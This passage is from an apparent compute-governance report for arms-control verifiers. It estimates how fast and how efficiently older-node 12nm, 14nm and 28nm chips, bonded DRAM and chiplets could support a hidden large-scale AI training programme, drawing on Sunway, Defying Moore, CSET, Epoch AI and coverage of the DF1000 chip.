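| Post-training limit in the Scher draft | 10²³ | 28 hours |
| Smallest reference workload | 10²⁴ | 11.6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 35 days |
| Second reference workload | 10²⁵ | 116 days |
| Third reference workload | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |

These times assume that the machine sustains its test speed for the whole run and that every operation is useful, and neither is likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that slow restarts after interruptions cut average utilisation from 21% to 18%. If a Sunway run lost the same share of its time, and a quarter of its operations were recalculation, as with Gopher, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about six months, but 10²⁴ FLOP would still take less than three weeks.

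*TensorMD* (2023), another scientific paper that used Sunway, states that China developed both the machine's processors and its network chips domestically. A Chinese fab therefore produced around 100,000 working 14nm processors of a domestic design, though the fab's own tools were not necessarily Chinese. The Next Platform could not establish what the computer cost or how much power it drew.

Sunway was never hidden in the sense that matters for an agreement, although its operators were discreet. According to Tom's Hardware, the developers kept the two Chinese machines off the public Top500 ranking to spare their partners' subcontractors trouble with the US government. But researchers published papers that described Sunway's processors, memory and network in detail, which a covert weapons programme would be unlikely to let its users do.

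### A simulated run on 2012 graphics cards

Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) uses simulation to test the limits of AI training on much older hardware, the GTX 580, an NVIDIA graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory. Researchers trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, on two of these cards in 2012. The card's processor was made on a 40nm process, older than any mature node considered here, and has no circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices.

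In the simulation, 16 million of these cards could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. The rounded figures imply that the cards would have worked at about half their rated speed.

The simulation assumes ideal conditions, including the most efficient division of work among the cards, and ignores cost when estimating the largest feasible run. Erdil and Besiroglu took most of the card's specifications from its datasheet but guessed several that affect the result, such as the delay in sending a message between cards and the share of peak speed a card can reach in practice. Nobody has built a training cluster of that size, so the result can't be checked against a real system.

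They compare the $5 billion with about $400 million for the 20,000 A100s used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship model. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports this as roughly a tenfold difference in cost. But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4's training run at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the simulated run. A run of that size would need about 3.2 million of the old cards, costing roughly $1 billion, or two and a half times as much as the A100s.

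Even so, comparing card prices alone understates the difference. At eight cards to a machine, 3.2 million cards would need 400,000 host computers, compared with 2,500 for the A100s, plus the network, buildings and electricity to run them. The simulation is useful evidence that a large run on slow chips is possible in principle, but weak evidence that a state could carry one out, especially in secret. The Decoder also notes that in Epoch AI's simulations, the V100's efficiency falls more steeply than that of newer GPUs as runs grow.

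### How a hidden programme would differ

OpenAI and Google could buy memory, network equipment and replacement parts openly. The V100 was a commercial product with mature software, and Google had years of experience with its own accelerators. A hidden programme would have to make its chips in an isolated factory and arrange its other hardware, software and expertise within a closed supply chain, and it couldn't ask outside engineers for help.

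Baidu's work on the Ascend 910 gives a rough idea of the software penalty. Its engineers first divided the model among 1,568 Ascend chips in the default way. When they adapted the division to the chip's weaknesses and used 1,920 chips, total speed rose 2.17-fold, according to *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, so each chip did almost 80% more work. The Ascend is newer than the chips considered here, but any team with an unfamiliar processor would face the same problem. An estimate for a hidden programme's first large run should start near the low end of the utilisation range, and rise if the programme has had time to improve its software.

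The published totals also leave out most of the work before the final run. Rae and colleagues call their figure a lower bound that excludes development and interruptions. Patterson and colleagues mention one project that used about as much compute for exploration as for the final training run. A programme copying published methods might need less exploration than the original developers, but a verifier who counts only the final run would underestimate how many chips the programme needs.

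All of these runs are tiny compared with current ones. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much useful computing as Gopher. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that speed, it could train Gopher in under an hour. The older runs therefore provide no direct evidence about training runs of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP on mature-node chips, so any estimate at that scale depends on extrapolation.

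But Gopher's abilities understate what its hardware could produce now. Using the same number of operations, DeepMind later trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text, and it performed better across a wide range of tests.

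## Estimating the speed and energy penalty of one older-node chip

If a state designed a 12nm or 14nm chip today, the chip's speed would depend on how much of the speed gap between old and new chips comes from transistors, which the state could not improve, and how much comes from chip design and number formats, which it could update.

Product comparisons mix all three. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell-generation B200 at 9,000 trillion dense operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which is 72 times the V100's 125 trillion with 16-bit numbers. But the B200's 16-bit rating is 2,250 trillion, so the shorter format accounts for a factor of four. The B200 also has two dies and the V100 has one, which accounts for another factor of two and leaves a ninefold gap per die. If the B200 packs its transistors about as tightly as the H100, density accounts for a factor of nearly four, and faster clocks and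 better design account for the rest.

Comparing the P100 with the V100 isolates the effect of chip design, and comparing 16-bit with 8-bit arithmetic on an H100 isolates the effect of number format. No pair of products isolates the effect of transistors, because companies redesign their chips whenever they change process. Estimating that effect requires data on the processes themselves.

### Why smaller transistors save energy

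A circuit uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge the transistor gates and wires connected to it:

**switching energy ∝ capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance is the amount of charge those gates and wires hold per volt. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, so each switch takes less energy. Power is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second. A University of Notre Dame lecture on chip scaling therefore lists capacitance, supply voltage and clock rate as the three things that determine power.

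Lower supply voltages also used to save energy. TSMC's 2020 annual report lists 0.9 volts at 28nm, 0.8 at 16nm and 12nm, and 0.75 at 10nm, 7nm and 5nm. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone cut it by 21% between 28nm and 16nm, by another 12% at 10nm, and by nothing after that. Later savings had to come from lower capacitance and less leakage. Engineers can run any chip below its usual voltage if they accept a slower clock, so a programme with plenty of chips and little electricity could trade speed for efficiency.

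Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that representing a bit in the wires outside a chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside. On a modern process, one 16-bit operation takes roughly 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations. Designers limit this energy use by storing numbers on the chip and reusing them many times.

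The energy needed to fetch data from external memory depends on the memory and the packaging, so it need not rise when the processor is made on an older node with larger transistors. But larger transistors leave less room for memory on the chip, so the processor has to fetch data more often.

### Relative area, power and speed from 28nm to 3nm

*Defying Moore* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025) makes the most optimistic detailed case for older nodes. It compares the area, power and delay (the time a signal takes to pass through) of the same circuit on processes from 16nm to 3nm. TSMC's annual reports give similar comparisons of die size and power that extend to 28nm. The table rescales the TSMC figures so that 12nm equals 1 throughout.

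| Quantity | 28nm | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, *Defying Moore* | – | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Area, TSMC | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Power, *Defying Moore* | – | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Power, TSMC | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Delay, *Defying Moore* | – | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Cost per transistor, *Defying Moore* | – | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

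The two sources' figures differ most at 3nm. In *Defying Moore*, moving a circuit from 12nm to 3nm makes it seven times smaller and 2.3 times less power-hungry, while TSMC's figures are about four times and 4.7 times.

The TSMC power figures are probably the better guide. *Defying Moore* relies on the method in *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017), which covers nodes only down to 7nm. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) compared that method with TSMC's published data for the step from 10nm to 7nm. The method predicted a 59% cut in area and a 9% cut in power, while TSMC reported cuts of 30–35% in area and 35% in power. The method therefore overstated the shrinkage and understated the power saving, and the 3nm columns differ in the same direction.

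NVIDIA's products provide a check on area. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the V100. That is between the 3.1 times that TSMC's figures imply for 5nm and the 4.5 times in *Defying Moore*. TSMC's die sizes include on-chip memory and input/output circuits as well as logic, so they don't describe a chip that is mostly arithmetic circuits.

The 28nm power figure is less certain, at about 2.2 to 4.3 times the power of 16nm. The high end comes from TSMC's series, and the low end from the 55% power saving that Wu and colleagues reported for the 16nm process. They also reported a 35% gain in speed, which means that a 28nm circuit has about 1.35 times the delay of a 16nm one.

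SemiWiki, a trade site, reports that TSMC's 2nm process uses 30% less power than its 3nm process, or runs 15% faster. On TSMC's figures, that power saving would widen the energy gap between 12nm and the newest process to between six and seven times.

### The estimate of a 2.9-fold gap

Denser and faster transistors speed up a whole chip only if arithmetic is what limits it. *Defying Moore* therefore sorts a neural network's operations by their bottleneck. Some are limited by arithmetic and some by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data. Others are limited by latency, because they involve too little work at once to keep the chip busy. The overall gain from a newer node is then:

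**speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)**

Each *r* is the share of running time on the older chip that goes to bandwidth-limited (bw), compute-limited (c) or latency-limited (l) operations. Each *s* is the number of times faster those operations run on the newer chip. To compare 12nm with 3nm at equal die size, *Defying Moore* sets the three values of *s* as follows:

- **s_bw = 1.** Connections for high-bandwidth memory exist for 16nm chips too, so both chips could have the same memory.
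- **s_c = 14.5.** A 3nm die holds 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry in the same space, and the circuits switch 2.165 times as fast.
- **s_l = 2.6.** Extra circuitry helps these operations less, so the model uses a power of the area gain. The square root of 6.7 reproduces the published result.

For large language models, the article takes 64% of the time as compute-limited and 10% as latency-limited, which leaves 26% for memory:

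1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 ÷ (0.260 + 0.044 + 0.039) = **2.9**

The memory term makes up three-quarters of the total. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no latency, the speedup could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8. The main result therefore depends much more on the 26% figure than on the transistors.

| Workload on the 12nm chip | Memory | Compute | Latency | Gap from 12nm to 3nm |
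|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, as assumed in *Defying Moore* | 26% | 64% | 10% | 2.9× |
| BERT training, as measured on a V100 | 25% | 72% | 3% | 3.2× |
| Large training run, little waiting for memory | 5% | 94% | 1% | 8.4× |

BERT is a small language model from 2018. A large training run would probably look more like the bottom row, because bigger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for memory. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers. With *n* at 1,000, the chip does nearly 700 operations for each number it reads or writes. With *n* at 12,000, roughly the width of GPT-3, it does 8,000.

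The bottom row is less extreme than it looks, because the 3nm chip would speed up arithmetic so much that it would take only 55% of the same job's total time. The article's 64% for BERT comes from a hypothetical 3nm chip, but the formula needs the share on the 12nm chip. If arithmetic took 64% of the time on the 3nm chip and memory took the rest, the 12nm chip would take 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 14.5, or 9.6 times as long.

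The article tests the formula by predicting how much faster an A100 is than a V100. For BERT, it predicted 2.3 times and the measured result was 2.1. Predictions for the other five benchmarks ranged from exactly right to 50% too high. But the test included the A100's higher memory bandwidth, so it supports the formula but not the assumption that memory stays the same, on which the estimated gap of 2.9 times depends. If the 3nm chip had three times the bandwidth, the gap on the article's workload would be 5.9 times.

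A 3nm die with 6.7 times the circuitry and 2.165 times the clock rate of the 12nm die would draw about six times as much power, assuming the power figures in *Defying Moore* are for equal clock rates. With TSMC's power figures, it would draw about three times as much. Limits on cooling may therefore prevent the newer chip from using its full advantage.

For a large training run, an assessor should plan on a roughly eightfold gap between 12nm and 3nm chips of equal size, and for smaller, memory-limited work, a 2.9-fold gap. Under the bottom row's assumptions, the gap between 12nm and 5nm, the node class of the H100, is about sixfold.

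### The simulated Galileo chips

*Defying Moore* then examines whether better design could make up for the older transistors. Its test case is Galileo, a proposed accelerator made of many small processing tiles. GPUs repeatedly move values in and out of large stores of working data. Galileo replaces much of the hardware for this with small programmable cores that send data to the tiles that need it, often to several at once. It also omits hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI doesn't.

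The article describes two 12nm versions, the G7, meant to compete with the A100, and the G5, meant to compete with the H100. The H100 in this comparison is the slower 350-watt card, whose peak 16-bit speed is about three-quarters of the figure used elsewhere in this report.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 (350 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm class |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
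| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

In simulation, the G7 trained models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 on average and ran them 2.5 times as fast. The G5 was only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference. It could not match the H100's peak performance because a larger die would have exceeded the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Both designs used several times less energy for the same work.

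The G5 lost to the H100 on BERT training, the benchmark closest to a modern language model. *Defying Moore* attributes the loss to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12nm chip could also have, and cites a published speedup of 6.7 times over the A100. The H100 card's 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second is only 4.8 times the A100's 16-bit peak, so the format explains only part of that speedup. The rest must have come from something else, such as better software, faster memory or a higher-powered version of the H100.

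Nobody has built a Galileo chip, and its 2.4 GHz clock rate is the most ambitious part of the design. That would be 70% faster than the A100's clock, although Galileo's transistors are slower. At the A100's 1.4 GHz, the G5's peak would fall to 344 trillion operations per second and the G7's to 189 trillion.

The benchmarks also allow Galileo a larger speedup than a large training run would. The G7 has about the same peak throughput as the A100, so its advantage comes from keeping its circuits busier, which works when the GPU is mostly idle. Google's LaMDA run kept its TPUs at 56.5% of their peak, so no chip with the same peak could have finished that run more than 1.8 times as fast. The benchmark suite predates today's language models and includes image classification, speech recognition and medical imaging.

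*Defying Moore* covers only training on a single node, because it treats methods for linking many chips as a separate matter. Memory capacity would also become a problem in a large run. Both Galileo designs have 40% of the memory of the GPUs they would replace, and a memory shortage already slowed the Gopher run.

Galileo shows that a GPU is not the most efficient way to use 12nm transistors for AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a working 12nm chip could match an H100 on the jobs that would matter to a hidden programme.

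### CSET's tenfold penalty

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, was far more pessimistic. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) estimates that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as comparable older ones over a three-year life. CSET's longer technical report attributes the difference to energy use and adds that older AI chips are also slower by a factor of the same order.

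Khan and *Defying Moore* measure different things:

| | CSET | *Defying Moore* |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity compared | Cost of computing, including electricity, over three years | Speed of one chip on benchmarks |
| Newer chips | 16nm and below | 3nm |
| Older chips | Above 16nm | 12nm |
| Chip design | Similar on both sides | Similar for the 2.9-fold gap; new for Galileo |

The tenfold penalty applies to 28nm chips but not to 14nm ones, because Khan counted everything at 16nm and below as state of the art. TSMC's power figures support the penalty at 28nm, where the same circuit uses nearly 14 times as much power as at 5nm. At 16nm or 12nm, it uses only about three times as much as at 5nm.

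CSET's costs also depend on modelled wafer prices. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) found those prices too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm. Correcting both errors would make old chips look even less cost-effective. But cost-effectiveness matters most to a company buying computing on the open market. A state that can't get newer chips may accept an electricity bill ten times as high, provided it can supply the power without drawing attention.

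Khan also estimates that specialised AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as general-purpose processors, and multiplies the two effects for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000. That combined figure does not apply to a hidden programme that makes its own AI chips, because it would already have the benefit of specialisation, even at 28nm.

### Speed per watt in real chips

Dividing peak speed by rated power shows how efficiency has changed across generations of NVIDIA chips. Both figures come from NVIDIA and are for its high-power data-centre modules. Current AI chips are typically rated at 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI.

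| Chip | TSMC process | Power (watts) | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed per watt | Relative to V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12nm | 300 | 125 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| A100 | 7nm | 400 | 312 | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| H100 | 4N (5nm class) | 700 | 989 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| B200 | 4nm | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.25 | 5.4 |

An H100 is almost eight times as fast as a V100 but only 3.4 times as energy-efficient. Based on TSMC's power figures, moving from 12nm should multiply efficiency by 2.1 at 7nm and by 3.2 at 5nm, close to the gains the A100 and H100 achieved over the V100. Better transistors therefore seem to explain most of the efficiency gain up to the H100. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 but uses a closely related process, so most of that gain probably came from design.

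These ratios are sensitive to how much power a chip is run at. The 350-watt H100 card in the Galileo comparison has a rated speed per watt of 2.2, about one and a half times that of the 700-watt version of the same processor, though the card may not be able to sustain its rated peak within 350 watts. A difference of less than 1.5 times between two products is therefore weak evidence about their transistors.

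Comparing chips in different number formats also makes the gap look wider. With 4-bit numbers, the B200's speed per watt rises to 9 teraflops, nearly 22 times the V100's 16-bit figure. The format accounts for a factor of four, leaving the 5.4 in the table. Shorter numbers need smaller arithmetic circuits and less data movement at any transistor size. For example, each lane of the 12nm Galileo design can do either one 16-bit or two 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle.

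Shorter numbers also let rounding errors build up during training, which developers limit with mixed precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with most of the matrix arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so a hidden programme could expect that format to work for large runs. Four-bit formats are better established for running models than for training them. For training on a new older-node chip, a careful estimate would therefore include a factor of two for 8-bit arithmetic but not the further factor of two for 4-bit.

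The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit H100-equivalents matters a lot for the V100, but it would not matter for a newly designed chip with proper 8-bit circuits. Such a chip would run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, as the H100 does.

### Three reference chips

The V100, already proven in the GPT-3 run, is the reference for a 12nm chip built without any later progress in design.

The H100 is a useful starting point for estimating the peak speed of a new 14nm chip. A die of the same size with 3.8 times fewer arithmetic circuits would peak at about 260 trillion 16-bit operations per second at the H100's clock rate. If the clock rate fell by half, in line with the delay figures in *Defying Moore*, the peak would be about 130 trillion. The central estimate is 200 trillion, which is between these two figures and close to the 188 trillion at which Groq, a US chip company, rates its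 14nm accelerator. The high estimate is 400 trillion, somewhat above what the larger Galileo chip would reach at the A100's clock rate.

The same comparison gives an estimate of energy use. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at its rated peak. Multiplying by the transistor penalty of 2.3 to 3.2 gives 1.6 to 2.3 picojoules, so an older-node chip doing 200 trillion operations per second would draw between about 330 and 450 watts, a range that includes the reference chip's 400 watts.

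The estimate for the 28nm chip is scaled down from the 14nm one. A die of the same area holds 2.3 times fewer circuits, and they run 1.35 times more slowly, which cuts throughput from 200 trillion operations per second to about 65 trillion. This is rounded down to 60 trillion to allow for the smaller on-chip memory. The chip would use 2.2 to 4.3 times as much energy per operation as the 14nm chip and draw roughly 260 to 520 watts, so 400 watts is again a fair central value. Google's first TPU, a 28nm chip for inference only, reached 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second in 2015, so the table's estimate of 120 trillion is plausible for a large modern die.

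| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Low to high | 8-bit peak | Power (watts) | H100-equivalents | Energy per 16-bit operation, relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100-class, 12nm | 125 | – | 62 | 300 | 0.13 | 3.4× |
| New design, 14nm | 200 | 130–400 | 400 | 400 | 0.20 | 2.8× |
| New design, 28nm | 60 | 40–120 | 120 | 400 | 0.06 | 9.4× |
| H100, for comparison | 989 | – | 1,979 | 700 | 1.00 | 1.0× |

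Matching one H100's 16-bit peak would take about eight V100s, five new 14nm chips or sixteen to seventeen new 28nm chips. A year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation would need about 8,500 V100s, 5,300 of the 14nm chips or 17,600 of the 28nm chips. The central 14nm and 28nm figures assume a competent design team and enough memory bandwidth to keep the arithmetic circuits supplied with data. An inexperienced team's first chip could perform below the low end of either range.

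## Memory, stacked dies and wafer-sized chips in place of smaller transistors

The speed estimates for new 14nm and 28nm chips assume memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic circuits busy. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for this. Designers who can't shrink the transistors can also bond ordinary memory directly onto the processor, join several dies in one package, or turn a whole wafer into one chip. These methods add silicon or shorten the distance data travels. They can save energy on moving data, but they don't reduce the energy a 14nm transistor uses each time it switches.

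### How much bandwidth a slower chip needs

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. If a job requires fewer operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed. The H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it must perform about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed.

Large matrix multiplications can reach that level. The chip keeps a square block of the result, *b* numbers on a side, in on-chip memory and updates it as inputs arrive. Each update takes 2*b*² operations and 4*b* bytes of 16-bit inputs, or *b*/2 operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs a block about 590 numbers wide, which occupies 1.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. Doubling the bandwidth would halve the block's width and cut its storage to a quarter. The saving matters on older nodes, where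 on-chip memory takes up more of the die.

Other steps in training, such as updating the parameters, involve only a few operations per byte.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway processor, 14nm | 55 | 0.3 | 180 |
| V100, 12nm | 125 | 0.9 | 140 |
| H100, 5nm class | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| New 14nm design with 1.6 TB/s | 200 | 1.6 | 125 |

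A slower chip needs less memory bandwidth to keep its processors supplied with data. The 14nm reference chip would match the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to compute with only 0.68 TB/s, and the 28nm one with 0.2 TB/s. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR gets 1.6 TB/s from memory that is probably closer to the LPDDR used in phones than to HBM. A 14nm training chip could therefore do without HBM, although its smaller on-chip memory would make it fetch some data more often.

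### HBM and Huawei's output

HBM is hard to make because it is a stack of thin memory dies. The manufacturer grinds wafers of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, down to tens of micrometres, runs copper connections vertically through the silicon and joins the dies one above another. If each of eight layers attached correctly 98% of the time, only 85% of the stacks would work. A packaging plant then places the stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires that link the two.

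Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will be 950PRs, which don't use HBM. The remaining chips, roughly half a million, depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Together they equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of NVIDIA's output that year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

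The shortage should ease as CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, expands. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period, so Huawei's weaker processors would become almost as large a problem as its memory.

These estimates concern chips on 5nm- to 7nm-class processes that compete with NVIDIA's. They show that control over HBM can restrict a state that already has fairly advanced logic. They are much weaker evidence about a hidden programme willing to use 14nm logic, because each 14nm chip needs only a fraction of the bandwidth. Memory capacity is a separate problem, as the Gopher run showed, but ordinary memory can supply that too, since the 950PR has 128 gigabytes, more than an H100.

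### Bonding DRAM onto logic

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon face to face through tiny copper pads, without solder. In the wafer-to-wafer version, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Separate production lines make the logic wafer and the DRAM wafer, each on its own process. Both wafers end in a layer of insulator dotted with copper pads in matching positions.
2. Polishing machines make the two surfaces extremely flat.
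3. A bonding machine aligns the wafers and brings them into contact, and the insulating surfaces stick together.
4. Heat makes the copper expand, so that facing pads meet and fuse.
5. The factory thins one wafer from the back to reach vertical connections for power and outside signals. It then inspects the bond and cuts the pair into stacked dies.

The main benefit of bonding memory to a processor is that data can pass through the whole face of the die, so bandwidth can grow as fast as computing capacity. In a conventional package, data enters and leaves through the die's edges. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area, and with it the number of arithmetic circuits, but only doubles the edge length available for connections.

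Carrying 6.4 TB/s takes about 51,000 connections at one billion bits per second each. With pads 10 micrometres apart, they would fit in about 5 square millimetres, so the speed of the DRAM is more likely to limit the bandwidth than the number of connections.

Wafer-to-wafer bonding lowers yield, the share of dies that work, because the factory can't choose which dies are paired. A good logic die may land on a bad memory die. If 70% of logic dies and 90% of memory dies work, only 63% of the pairs will work, even if every bond succeeds. Bonding individually tested dies onto a wafer avoids this problem but is slower. According to Epoch AI, US export controls don't cover most of the machines used for the two methods.

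Heat is also a problem, because DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks faster when the memory is hot, and stacking puts the memory directly against the hottest part of the package. Older nodes have a slight advantage here. The 14nm reference chip would release about 0.5 watts per square millimetre, compared with nearly 0.9 for an H100.

### Wei Shaojun's proposal

In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed this approach as a way around export controls. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, a translation of his speech, describes a 14nm logic die with 18nm DRAM bonded to it. Wei said the combination could perform comparably to NVIDIA's 4nm chips. The design would also be "software-defined", meaning software could rearrange the circuits and the paths between them to suit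 each job.

Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives two figures from the speech, 120 trillion operations per second and 2 trillion operations per second per watt, which together imply a 60-watt chip. NVIDIA's A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, more than twice as high, so Tom's Hardware's description of the design as well ahead of the A100 can be true only of its efficiency. Wei gave no technical details, and it was unclear whether a working chip existed.

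The efficiency figure is much harder to believe than the speed. The H100 achieves 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt with far better transistors. Based on the estimates for the 14nm reference chip, a chip with the speed Wei claimed would draw about 190 to 280 watts, three to five times his figure.

Shorter connections to memory can't account for a gap that large. External memory uses about 5 picojoules per bit, so an H100 fetching data at its full rate uses roughly 134 of its 700 watts on memory. Eliminating all of that would cut the chip's power use by less than a fifth. Wei may have been quoting a figure for a shorter number format.

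He also said that a computing centre built this way would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture. If he was referring to the same chip, the traditional architecture performs only 0.3 trillion operations per second per watt, which is worse than a V100. An 85% saving over such a weak baseline isn't evidence that the chip can match a current GPU.

### The DF1000

In July 2026, Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up that Wei founded, presented a much larger chip along these lines, the DF1000. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) gives the company's specifications: a 14nm process, 520 trillion operations per second in bfloat16, 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s for links to other chips. Its peak speed is 53% of an H100's, and its memory bandwidth is nearly twice as high. The DF1000 needs only about 80 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed,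 so its circuits should be idle for lack of data less often than an H100's.

*China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the company's claim that its copper pads are less than a micrometre apart. The bandwidth is plausible, since much coarser pads could carry 6.4 TB/s. *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes a three-layer stack holding the logic and DRAM. It calls the speed a measured result but doesn't name a tester.

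The launch coverage gives no die area, power draw or memory capacity. The reference estimates can stand in for the first two:

| Assumption about the 14nm logic | Full-size dies needed for 520 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| Low estimate, 130 trillion per die | 4.0 |
| Central estimate, 200 trillion per die | 2.6 |
| High estimate, 400 trillion per die | 1.3 |

Even at the high estimate, the DF1000 would need more logic than fits on one full-size die, meaning a die as large as the H100's, which is close to the reticle limit. The speed would therefore be surprising from a single die's worth of 14nm logic, but it is credible if the package contains several.

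At 1.6 to 2.3 picojoules per operation, the chip would draw about 830 to 1,200 watts. At the efficiency Wei claimed in 2025, it would draw 260 watts. Measuring power during a real training run would show which estimate is closer, and would be more useful to an assessor than another peak-speed figure.

Reports conflict on whether deliveries have begun. Chen wrote on 13 July that the chip was ready for mass production and that the company expected to start shipping by the end of the year. Four days later, 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026) reported that staff at the company's exhibition stand said volume deliveries had already begun. Neither report gives the number of chips.

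The only later test result comes from a weak source, 赛博工位 (2026), *东方算芯和其他国产AI芯片比，核心优势到底是啥呀？*, which carries a notice of AI authorship. It reports that a cluster of 128 cards completed 72 hours of uninterrupted training in October. The cluster would have the peak speed of 67 H100s. At 30% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, half the Scher draft's threshold for monitoring a training run. It could reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about two months. Completing 72 hours would show that the machines are reasonably stable, but not how fast or efficiently they train.

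According to TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026), Wei acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields and that access to advanced nodes ultimately limits performance. Dongfang Suanxin still planned to launch a chip twice as fast, the DF2000, in the last quarter of 2026.

The DF1000 matters to a verifier even if its efficiency is ordinary. 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026) reports that the company was founded in May 2024 and has over 500 staff. A team of that size, building on earlier university research, took just over two years to announce a large 14nm accelerator with an entirely Chinese supply chain. The chip also contains no HBM, so an inspector who identifies AI chips by their HBM would miss it.

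Other Chinese firms are working on bonded memory. Hsiao (2026), in *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*, reports on processors for devices outside data centres. 雷峰网's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片* reports that another company has its first working chip with four layers of DRAM. Both reports suggest that the skill is spreading beyond one start-up, though neither is evidence of a chip that could train large models.

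### Several small dies in place of a large one

A chiplet is one of several dies that work together in a single package. Chiplets let designers exceed the reticle limit, which is about 850 square millimetres. They also waste less silicon, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, then:

**yield = e^(−defect density × die area)**

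Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those dies work, the process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on it would work.

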